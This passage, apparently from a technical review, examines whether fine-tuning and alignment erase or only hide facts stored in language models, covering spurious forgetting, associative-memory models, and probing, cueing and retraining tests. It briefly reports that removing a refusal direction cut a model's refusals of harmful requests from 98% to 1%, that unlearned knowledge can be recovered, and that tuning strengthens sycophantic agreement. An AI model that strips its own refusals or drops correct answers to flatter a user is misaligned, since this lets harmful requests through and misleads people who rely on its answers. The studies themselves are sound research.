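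Zheng and colleagues call forgetting spurious when a model gets worse at an old task but can recover through training on data that shares no knowledge with that task. They attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply knowledge to a task, not agreement with human preferences. The idea resembles Kotha and colleagues' account of biased task inference. *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) suggests that the damage mainly affects the first three to five tokens of an answer, and that a wrong start then makes the rest of the answer wrong too.

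The changes in the weights partly support this explanation. In the first 150 steps, the weights moved within nearly the same space of directions as when the model learned to answer questions, which suggests that training was undoing that earlier learning. Later changes, especially in the lowest layers, went in nearly unrelated directions. Freezing the lowest layers raised the final accuracy on the original questions from 11% to 44%. Mixing in a fifth of the old questions raised it to 77%.

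### Old facts that return on their own

Zheng and colleagues needed old questions to bring the answers back. But in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a case where old facts return while the model trains only on new ones.

They also used biographies with six details per person. For each detail, such as birthplace or employer, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from one half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the other. Once a model could recall every fact about both groups, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people without showing it the old ones again.

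The result depended on the new people's answers. When these came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, to 94% after 1,000 steps in a transformer of the standard design. When they all came from group B's half, recall of group B barely changed at first, but recall of group A went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** it fell to 53% by step 30, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
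- **Recovery:** it rose to 93% as the model learned them.
- **Erosion:** it then slid to 75%.

In a simpler transformer without feed-forward layers, accuracy fell as low as 12%. Even then, for 86% of the facts, the model ranked the right answer above every other answer in group A's half. Each half contains roughly 60 to 110 answers, so luck cannot explain this. A multiple-choice test with options only from that half would have missed most of the collapse.

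### A small model of the collapse

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues reduced the transformer to an *associative memory*, a network that links each *key* (the subject of a fact) to a *value* (its answer). The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is a component shared by all keys, because questions about birthplaces, for example, have much in common. The component eᵢ is random and specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys share. The network computes

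hᵢ = W₁kᵢ

zᵢ = W₂ ( √d hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖ )

The hidden state hᵢ is the network's d-dimensional internal representation of the fact. The *normalisation* divides hᵢ by its length ‖hᵢ‖, which gives every hidden state the same length. The output zᵢ contains a score for each possible answer, and a higher score means a higher probability. Training adjusts the weight matrices W₁ and W₂.

#### Why all the old facts move together

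Let δ_b be the error of new fact b, meaning the direction in which its hidden state would have to move to make the prediction worse. Training changes W₁ so that the state moves the other way. But W₁ also produces the hidden states of old facts, so an old fact a moves too:

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ (k_b · k_a) δ_b

The sum runs over the n new facts. The product k_b · k_a measures how much the two keys overlap. In a space with many dimensions, random components are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is close to α for every pair. The equation becomes

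dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error on the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact a is, so all the old facts move in the same direction at the same speed.

This common shift is large only if the errors do not cancel. At first, the model spreads its guesses for new people over both halves of the answers. If the correct answers are all in group B's half, every error adds the same push towards that half. If the correct answers come from both halves, most of the pushes cancel, so recall declines only slowly.

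The shift also happens much faster than the learning of individual facts. The common part of the errors affects every hidden state with weight α, while a single fact's own error affects its state with weight 1/n. In Palit and colleagues' simulations, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the common part's weight was 64 times larger.

#### Why the shift hides facts without scrambling them

Suppose that the old facts in group A have Manchester bands as answers, while those in group B and all the new facts have London bands. Leaving normalisation aside, adding the same vector to every hidden state adds the same amounts to the scores for every question. With invented scores, this is what happens to the question about the Boardwalk club if fine-tuning adds 6 points to each London band:

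| Answer | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 5 | 86% | 5 | 9% |
| The Smiths | 3 | 12% | 3 | 1% |
| Blur | 1 | 2% | 7 | 66% |
| The Kinks | 0 | 1% | 6 | 24% |

The model now answers "Blur", but Oasis is still 7.4 times as likely as The Smiths. The shift harms facts about London bands much less, because it raises the probability of all their likely answers together.

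Subtracting 6 points from every London band's score would make the model answer "Oasis" again. The same correction would work for all the other questions about Manchester bands. Because it is identical for every question, it cannot contain the answer to any of them, so the model must have stored any fact that the correction restores.

The small network behaved this way. When its recall of group A was lowest, it recalled 17% of the group's facts but ranked the right answer first within the correct half for 93% of them. When the researchers removed the part of the update to W₁ that acts on the shared component μ, recall returned to 100%.

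#### Why the shift reverses

Because normalisation fixes the length of each hidden state, a larger shared part leaves less room for the part that identifies the fact. Let s be the size of the shift and σ the size of the individual part. For the new facts, the average lead of the correct answer over the model's current prediction is

M = √d (s γ_shared + σ γ_individual) / √(s² + σ²)

The two γ terms measure how strongly the shared and individual directions favour the correct answer. A negative value means that a direction favours wrong answers. Training changes s in whichever direction raises M. Taking the derivative with respect to s, with the γ terms held at their current values, gives Palit and colleagues' equation for the shift:

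ds/dt = α √d σ ( σ γ_shared − s γ_individual ) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

At the start of training, moving towards London bands improves the guesses, so γ_shared is positive and the shift grows. The individual parts of the new facts still favour wrong answers, so γ_individual is negative and the second term makes the shift grow faster. In effect, the shift outweighs the misleading individual parts.

Once the guesses are all London bands, the shared direction cannot help the model choose between them, for example between Blur and The Kinks, so γ_shared drops to about zero. Meanwhile, the model slowly learns the individual answers, and γ_individual becomes positive. The shift now weakens the useful individual part. With s = 3 and σ = 1, for example, that part has only 32% of the strength it would have without the shift. Training therefore reduces the shift, and because the old facts share it, they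 become accessible again.

Without normalisation, the equation is ds/dt = α γ_shared, which has no term to reverse the shift. In the simulations without normalisation, the old facts stayed hidden permanently. A fuller version of the equation, which lets s and σ differ between new facts, matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range.

#### Why some of the loss remains

The recovery is incomplete partly because some of the bias towards the new answers is in W₂, which comes after the normalisation, so nothing reverses it. Freezing W₂ raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

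The other reason is that keys do not overlap by exactly α. Each old fact overlaps slightly more with some new facts than with others, so training on the new facts also causes small changes in the network's output that differ for each old fact. These changes are random with respect to the old fact's answer, and nothing in training on new facts tends to undo them. When the network got an old fact wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer of the new fact with the most similar key as the answer of a randomly chosen new fact.

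This slow erosion affected final recall more than the collapse did. Palit and colleagues prevented the collapse entirely by removing the shared part of every update, but after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of group A's facts, compared with 51% when they let the collapse happen.

### Removing the shift from trained models

The same explanation holds in the transformers trained on biographies. For each type of detail, the researchers calculated the average change in scores across group A's facts and subtracted it. In the standard transformer, this raised recall at the lowest point of the collapse from 53% to 99%, leaving only the slow decline.

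The timing also fits. Changing the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) and the batch size moved the bottom of the simpler transformer's collapse from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned 36% to 44% of the new facts by that point. That percentage depends on the number of new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, the recovery began only after the model could recall 89% of the new facts. A higher learning rate also made the collapse deeper, which the equation for the shift does not explain.

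Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a base model trained on real text. They tracked 422 real facts, of which the model recalled 87%, and fine-tuned it on one of two sets of new facts. One set paired invented people with random employers, cities, countries and languages. The other paired real products with their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old answer.

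Old facts in a pretrained model come up in many kinds of prompt, so the researchers edited the weights instead of the scores. They removed the *top singular direction* from the update to each weight matrix. This direction is the pattern that accounts for more of the change than any other, and it made up about 15% of a typical update, measured by squared size.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts, after the edit |
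|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

After 400 steps, the edit restored about two-thirds of the lost recall in the run with invented people and three-quarters in the run with products. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The edit also removed some of the new facts, but it did more than take the model back to an earlier point in training. At the point where the unedited model had learned 66% of the products, it recalled 72% of the old facts, while the edited model with the same product score recalled 79%.

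Recall of old facts recovered by itself only in the run with invented people. Palit and colleagues think it didn't in the run with products because a product's name hints at its manufacturer, as a car's name suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping with the new facts and training never removes it. The two sets of facts differ in other ways, so this explanation needs further tests. If it is right, alignment could produce a lasting shift, because all the example responses share a helpful style and a shift towards that style would remain useful.

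Fine-tuning also briefly improved recall of the old facts, from 87% to about 93% in the first 25 to 30 steps. OLMo had answered 54 of them wrongly at the start, but in 47 of those cases it already ranked the right answer above all other possible answers, and only words that did not answer the question ranked higher. All the gains came from these 47. Training on unrelated facts had taught the model that an answer should come next, which made knowledge it already stored more accessible.

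### A grammar with deleted rules

Alignment often trains a model on a narrower range of text than pretraining did, and rarely teaches it hundreds of new facts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of narrowing with an invented grammar.

In this grammar, a symbol expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, and four levels of expansion produce a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, like different ways to phrase the same thought. A small transformer learned all six from a million batches of text. The researchers then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of the six. This text introduced no new rules, and only the absence of the other three expansions discouraged the model from using them.

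The researchers tracked how often the model used deleted rules in its own output and whether it still represented a deleted expansion the same way as its synonyms. They also tested whether it could use a passage containing deleted rules to predict what came next.

The share of deleted rules in the output quickly fell from about half to nearly zero, starting with the lowest level of the grammar. The representations stayed almost the same for orders of magnitude longer, and the model kept using deleted rules in the context to make good predictions. Both then declined at about the same time.

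Prompting could not bring the deleted rules back. Even when half of the rules in a prompt were deleted ones, the model processed the prompt correctly but continued it almost entirely with rules that had not been deleted. By contrast, Kotha and colleagues recovered suppressed abilities by translating prompts.

#### Why the two losses depend differently on the learning rate

Models usually train with an optimiser called Adam, which adjusts each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, however large the gradient is. If the training data keep pushing a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, most of them cancel. Their variances add up to η²t, so the typical distance is the square root of that, η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is therefore

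t = D/η for a steady push

t = (D/η)² for random pushes

For a distance of 0.01, this gives:

| Learning rate | Steps with a steady push | Steps with random pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at three learning rates (η) spanning a factor of ten. The time to stop using the deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, and the time for the representations to change was proportional to 1/η². This suggests that the data steadily push the model away from the deleted rules, while the representations wear away through accumulated noise from random differences between batches.

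A further test supports this. The researchers changed the training loss to ignore tokens the model had already made very unlikely. The model stopped suppressing the deleted rules further, but their representations decayed exactly as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

The formulas also imply that a lower learning rate does less damage for the same amount of learning. If ηt stays fixed, the random movement η√t is proportional to √η. Training for ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate would reduce the random movement by a factor of about three.

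The theory is less complete for the quick loss. Rules at higher levels of the grammar take longer to disappear, by a factor of roughly √3 per level when three expansions remain. Luo and colleagues derive this from the strength of the first update, but their argument is sound only for the lowest level, and they leave the higher levels as an open problem.

#### Weight decay

Many developers use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η and coefficient λ, it pulls the weights most of the way to zero in about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 steps if η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. When this took fewer steps than noise needed to damage the representations, weight decay destroyed them sooner. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values instead delayed the damage, and a strong enough pull prevented it. Neither method changed how quickly the model stopped using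 the deleted rules, because that required the weights to move only slightly.

#### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues also retrained partly fine-tuned models on the full grammar. Models that had stopped using the deleted rules but still represented them relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than an untrained model learned them. After very long fine-tuning, models kept this advantage only at the top level.

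Relearning began to slow before the representations had changed, probably because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less likely, which took more steps to reverse. Slow relearning alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost knowledge. This experiment was also run only once.

#### Forgetting French

In a test with real language, the researchers trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100. Until about step 100, its ability to represent French remained intact, judging by whether it could distinguish real sentences from scrambled ones, and it could relearn French almost immediately. From about step 1,000, relearning took nearly as long as for a model trained only on English. Results were similar for English and Turkish,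 which have much less in common.

The slow loss, the decay in the representation of French, began after fine-tuning on only 0.1% as much text as pretraining, which lasted 100,000 steps of the same size. SmolLM3's developers used a larger share for post-training, so alignment data could be enough to damage stored knowledge. The comparison is loose because SmolLM3 is far larger and its post-training did not remove an entire language.

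### Two accounts of quick and slow loss

Both groups found that a model quickly loses access to what it has learned and only later loses the content, but they attribute these losses to different causes.

| | Palit and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the data | New facts, with answers from one region | Some familiar forms disappear |
| Quick loss | All old facts shift towards the new answers | The model stops producing the missing forms |
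| Can further fine-tuning reverse the quick loss? | Yes, if the model has to learn each new fact separately | No |
| Cause of the slow loss | Small pushes from individual new facts | Random movement of the weights |
| What slows it | The model finishes learning the new facts | A pull towards the pretrained weights |

The difference in the slow loss probably comes from the data. Once a model has learned a fixed list of facts almost perfectly, few errors remain to cause weight changes that disturb older facts. But a model can never predict every token of varied text, so each batch keeps pushing the weights in a slightly different direction. Alignment data are closer to varied text, which suggests that this random movement could continue throughout training.

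Neither account fully explains the collapse that Zheng and colleagues observed. Zheng and colleagues drew the answers for old and new people from the same lists, but in Palit and colleagues' experiments such overlap led to a slow decline, not a collapse. Palit and colleagues suggest only that the common shift they describe may be one form of the lost task alignment.

If noise causes lasting damage, removing it should help. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) tested this on two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on seven tasks. Abro and Tahir kept the strongest patterns in each weight update and deleted the many weak ones that looked like random noise. In the 30 cases where fine-tuning had lowered a score on another test by at least three points, the deletion recovered 81% of the loss on average. The models kept about 97% of their scores on the tasks they were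 fine-tuned on.

This seems to contradict the OLMo experiment, where removing the strongest pattern brought facts back. Both results can be true if the strongest pattern carries a common shift in one case and useful learning in the other. Abro and Tahir provide weaker evidence that the facts had survived, because their method needs the original weights and restores them along most directions, so it could put back information that fine-tuning had erased. Only five of their 30 cases tested knowledge.

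### From small experiments to alignment training

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and none measured the effect of RLHF or DPO on stored facts. Luo and colleagues tried to extend their result to larger models by fine-tuning code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use a single formatting style, but the quick and slow losses separated only in some cases.

Narrow training does produce a common shift in larger models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on narrow material such as false facts about baking. Training had shifted the models' internal activity even on unrelated text. The shift was so consistent that an AI agent given it could identify the general subject of the training in 91% of cases. Removing the shift improved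 predictions of ordinary text in two of the three models they tested for this.

Alignment data are much broader, and Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after ordinary chat training. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents also weakened the shift substantially. The collapse in the biography experiments may therefore be much more severe than anything alignment causes. But the method detects signs of a subject, so it could miss a shift towards a cautious tone or a particular format.

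To tell whether a real alignment run follows either timescale, a developer would need to save the model often, especially in the first hundred steps, and ask each saved version the same questions. Checkpoints saved only at the end of each training stage would miss a collapse that had already reversed.

For each fact, the developer should record whether the model gives the answer and where the answer ranks among plausible alternatives. If the model gives the answer less often but its rank holds steady, the fact is probably hidden. Subtracting the average change in scores across similar questions would show how much of the loss comes from a shift they all share. Running probes on each saved version of the model would show when the slower loss began.

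Repeating a run at a lower learning rate is another way to test whether a steady push from the training data or accumulated noise causes the loss of facts. Suppose a model loses the internal representation of half the tracked facts by step 2,000. If the same loss takes until about step 4,000 at half the learning rate, a steady push is the likely cause. If it takes until about step 8,000, accumulated noise is more likely. The learning rate usually changes during a run, so the two schedules would need the same shape, with the second stretched over the extra steps.

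## How can lost knowledge be told apart from knowledge that is only hard to reach?

If a base model names Oasis and its aligned version does not, a researcher has to test whether the aligned version still stores the name.

Six kinds of test can help. If a model gives the right answer in one of them, that is good evidence that the fact survived, as long as the model couldn't have guessed the answer or learned it during the test. A failure is weaker evidence that the fact was lost, because another test might have succeeded. Researchers have used these tests to show that assistants store many facts they don't readily give. They have rarely tested the same facts before and after alignment, so it is much less clear how often alignment is the reason an assistant doesn't give a fact it stores.

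### Changing the prompt

The simplest test is to reword the question, add context or let the model reason before it answers. If the model then gives the right answer, and the prompt did not reveal it, the fact survived. Failed prompts do not prove that the fact is lost. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), for example, changed prompts and worked examples recovered almost nothing of what a model had been trained to forget, but further training recovered nearly all of it.

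A correct answer can mislead if the prompt gives too much away. When a question mentions the Gallagher brothers, a model would answer "Oasis" even if it had stored nothing about the Boardwalk.

Calderon and colleagues used prompts to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. The model then either completed the sentence or answered a question about the missing part. To check recall, they used four questions without the article. Two were direct, and two reversed the fact, as when "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" becomes "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"

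They drew eight responses to each question and graded it as

g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

which leaves out responses that were too vague to mark. A model *encodes* a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks with the article. It *knows* the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four questions without it. "Thinking" means reasoning before the answer. Calderon and colleagues tested recall with and without it, but always tested encoding without it, so that a model could not work out an answer it had not stored.

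| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts even though they had encoded them. With thinking, that fell to 11% to 12%. (The paper's introduction gives the first range as 25% to 33%, but its detailed results support 26% to 34%.)

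Some of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but counts as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, with or without the article, and the results are independent. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. Real results are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reversed ones for 74%, so many failures remain even when only two questions are counted.

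The article's text might also help a model guess the answers. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 14.3% of them, so the text did not make the answers obvious. A stronger model could still make better guesses from the same text.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model find an answer it has stored.

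Calderon and colleagues' study includes no pairs of base and aligned models, so it does not isolate the effect of alignment. A base model might recall rare or reversed facts just as poorly. Gemma 3 27B, which lost many lake areas in Khalil and Mourad's test, encoded about 40% of Calderon and colleagues' facts but could not recall them directly. Testing its base and aligned versions on these facts would show how much of that 40% came from alignment.

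### Supplying the first token

A model may be able to complete an answer but fail to start it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* by starting the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model finish. They used 16 instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and limited their main results to answers of at least two tokens, so that the supplied token was never the whole answer.

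The one-token cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share corrected was 40% to 50% in all but the three weakest models. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, so the gain depended on the right token.

A short cue can have a large effect because it removes every answer that starts differently:

P(answer | first token) = P(answer) / P(all answers that start with that token)

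Suppose a model gives "Oasis" a probability of 2%, and all other answers with the same first token add up to 0.5%. If the prompt supplies that first token as a cue, the probability of "Oasis" rises to 2/2.5, or 80%. The cue can elicit an answer that a few samples would probably miss.

Giving a model the start of an answer can also let it guess correctly from partial knowledge. A model that has stored only that the Boardwalk was in Manchester might complete "O" as "Oasis" because no other Manchester band starting with O is as famous.

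To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as a city. They tested each question with the first token of its own correct answer and with the first token of its partner's, choosing pairs in which the model had given the two tokens similar probabilities. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's top candidates. The four models they tested changed their answers about equally often with either token, but continued the correct token more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. If a model recognises some correct first tokens and is at chance on the rest, it recognises between 20% and 33% of them.

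The models therefore stored something about many answers they had not considered, but the share of errors a cue corrects doesn't measure how many of the missing facts a model stores. A test without a cue provided further evidence. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, it got at least one correct answer for 77% of the questions it had corrected with the cue, compared with 59% of all the questions it had originally got wrong.

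If the cue fails, the fact may still be stored, because the model may go wrong later in the answer or the first token may carry too little information. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the gains were among the smallest of the seven languages tested.

Alignment changes the start of a response more than the rest, so the cue should help an aligned model more than its base version. Sok and colleagues did not test base models, but the comparison would be easy to run on the lake areas that Gemma 3 no longer gives.

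### Recognising the answer

A multiple-choice question tests whether a model can recognise an answer it doesn't produce. If the model reliably picks "Oasis" over other Manchester bands, it has probably stored a link between the band and the club. The wrong options must be plausible, or the model can find the answer by elimination.

Asking a question repeatedly rules out only some lucky guesses. Calderon and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question eight times and shuffled the four options. A model that picks at random each time would be right more than half the time on only about 3% of questions. But if a model favours one of the options for no good reason, it will choose that option in every order and be right on about a quarter of questions. To measure this kind of guessing, a researcher needs questions about facts the model cannot have learned.

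A model can recognize an answer that it fails to recall. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer answers to reversed questions than to direct ones. When given options to choose from, nine models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models had therefore stored links in both directions, even though they had trouble producing some of the answers.

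A wrong answer to a multiple-choice question does not prove that the model lacks the fact. The right answer may rank a close second, or the model may handle the format badly. Lettered options can also be less familiar to a base model than to an aligned one, which makes comparing the two directly less reliable.

### Reading the model's internal states

A model's internal activity can contain information that its answers do not. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

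For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not appeared. They then scored every candidate in several ways and measured knowledge as

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

One score was the probability that the model would produce the answer. Another came from a linear probe that read the model's internal activity as it processed the question and answer together. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions so that it could not memorise the answers.

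One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The scores from Gemma 2 9B were:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
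| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

The production probabilities scored the right answer higher than the wrong one in three of the eight pairs, so K is 0.375. The probe scored the right answer higher in all eight, so K is 1.

On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the K of the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that no correct answer appeared in any wording and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

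The smaller figures could include some luck. A probe that ranked candidates at random would put one right answer above ten wrong ones 9% of the time, and would succeed more often on the Volvo question, which had only four wrong candidates. However, the probe's correct training examples were answers the models produced readily, so a probe that had merely learned to spot likely answers would have ranked the unsampled ones low. A better check would add false answers of the same type that the model also never samples, then count how often the probe ranks one of those first.

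The probe also reads the model's reaction to an answer the researcher supplies, so it tests recognition, and the model may be unable to use the same information to produce the answer. If a probe fails, the information may still be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Like the cueing study, this study included no base models, so its results show that aligned models have hidden knowledge but not that alignment hid it.

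### Retraining on other facts

If brief training on other facts brings back the missing ones, the weights must still have held them, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people. Deeb and Roger (2024) used similar reasoning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to test knowledge that developers had tried to remove. Training on related facts that could not be used to guess the tested ones recovered 88% of the original accuracy.

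Whether retraining recovers missing answers can depend on the data used. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on examples about the same people in a different format did not recover the answers, but retraining on examples about different people in the same format did. A failure to recover knowledge may therefore mean only that the retraining data was in the wrong format.

Retraining can also appear to restore facts that were never stored. For example, if it teaches a model to give the right type of answer, some new guesses will be correct. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied models that store facts as a network of linked entities and found that a comparison model retrained without the deleted facts also seemed to recover them after the same update. Researchers should therefore count only the recovery beyond what such a model achieves.

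Recovering a fact through retraining, even in a well-controlled test, can show that the original model stored the fact, but not that any prompt would have brought it out. Retraining changes the weights and so produces a new model, as *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

#### Retraining during instruction tuning

*Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to real instruction tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B for ten epochs (full passes through the data). At successive epochs, they tested the model, then trained a copy on as many tokens of ordinary web text as there were in one epoch of the instruction data. They chose text that the model family already predicted well, so it should have taught the copy little new.

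For the 7B model, copies from the first four epochs regained or exceeded the base model's scores, but later copies did not. Copies of the 13B model stopped recovering after only two epochs. Zhang, Cao and colleagues call the early losses "pseudo forgetting" and the later ones "actual forgetting". This is some of the most relevant evidence that instruction tuning first hides knowledge and later erodes it, as in the experiments on small models.

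This evidence is still far from conclusive. The study used two multiple-choice benchmarks, and the 7B model's scores on one of them, MMLU, all fell between 41% and 47%. It compared the retrained copies with an untouched base model, so some of the early recovery could have come from the extra web text. The later copies might also have recovered more with longer retraining.

### Undoing part of the weight change

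A researcher who has the weights from before and after alignment can reverse part of the change and see whether missing facts return. Palit and colleagues did this with OLMo by removing the strongest pattern from each weight update.

The correction itself may contain the fact. At the extreme, undoing everything alignment changed gives back the base model, which will name Oasis even if alignment had erased the name completely. A small correction is less likely to contain the fact because it holds less information. In a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix, specifying a single pattern takes about 4,000 numbers, while specifying the whole matrix takes 4 million. A correction is also stronger evidence that the knowledge survived alignment if the researcher designs it using some of the facts and it restores others.

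If the correction fails, alignment may still have only hidden the facts. The change that hides them could be spread over many patterns, or mixed with changes that the model needs to answer at all.

Retraining may work in much the same way. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that training a network on unrelated logical clauses restored erased ones, largely by reversing the weight change that had erased them. Success on both tests may therefore not count as independent evidence.

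### Comparing the insides of base and aligned models

Some researchers compare where two models process factual information instead of looking for individual facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their post-trained versions. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While a model judged the false statement, they replaced its internal activity at one position with the matching activity from the true statement. If this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", that position carried relevant information.

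Du and colleagues repeated this for every layer and token to produce a map. The maps for the base and Instruct versions of Llama had correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. They conclude that post-training barely changes where a model stores facts.

Finding that a model stores facts in the same location before and after alignment does not prove that it still stores the same facts. Suppose alignment erased 30 facts out of 100, and replacing the model's internal activity has no effect for an erased fact. The average effect would shrink by 30% at every location, but the map of effects would keep its shape. Du and colleagues rescaled each map to its own range, which would remove the difference, and a correlation does not depend on scale anyway, so the two maps would look identical even though 30 facts were gone.

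Du and colleagues also moved internal activity between the base and post-trained models. Activity from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. An aligned model can therefore still use the base model's representation of a fact, which counts against the idea that alignment makes such representations unusable. But because the base model supplies the information, this test doesn't show that the aligned model could have produced it alone.

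Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's activity that controls refusals. Removing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the direction found in the base model cut them only to 95%. This suggests a way to identify withheld knowledge, because a model that gives a fact once its refusal direction is removed had already stored that fact.

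*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how a user's mistaken opinion changes a model's answer, and found a similar result for *attention heads*, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, nine of the ten heads most important for retrieving an answer were the same before and after instruction tuning, and the ten had nearly the same average effect (0.118 in one version and 0.117 in the other). The ten heads that most strongly carried the user's opinion had more than twice as much effect after tuning (0.116, compared with 0.051 before).

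Chen and colleagues used only questions that a model could answer correctly without the user's opinion, so this comparison could not detect a lost fact. The questions were multiple-choice, and "retrieval" meant carrying the right option from the prompt to the output. Tuning barely changed this retrieval step but strengthened the influence of the user's opinion, so an aligned model might abandon a correct answer it could otherwise give if a user wrongly insists that The Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk.

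### An experiment that could settle the question

The best experiment would extend the checkpoint comparison described earlier, following the same facts from the base model through SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. Researchers would run all six tests on every checkpoint, with the same questions and sampling settings. The facts should range from famous to obscure and have names as answers, since numbers are easier to guess.

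Researchers should first remove any tracked facts that appear in the alignment data, because training could teach or refresh them. They should also choose the facts using one set of the base model's answers and measure its accuracy with another. If they choose facts that the base model answered correctly, some of those answers will have been lucky, so accuracy will fall on the next test even without training.

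#### Controls for guessing

Each test should include invented facts that look like the real ones, so that any success on them must be a guess. Among the facts that the base model gives but the aligned model does not, let h be the share that pass a test, such as a probe. Let f be the share of invented facts that pass, and t the share of facts that pass among those the aligned model still gives. If missing facts that are still stored pass as often as the facts it gives, then the stored share of the missing facts is

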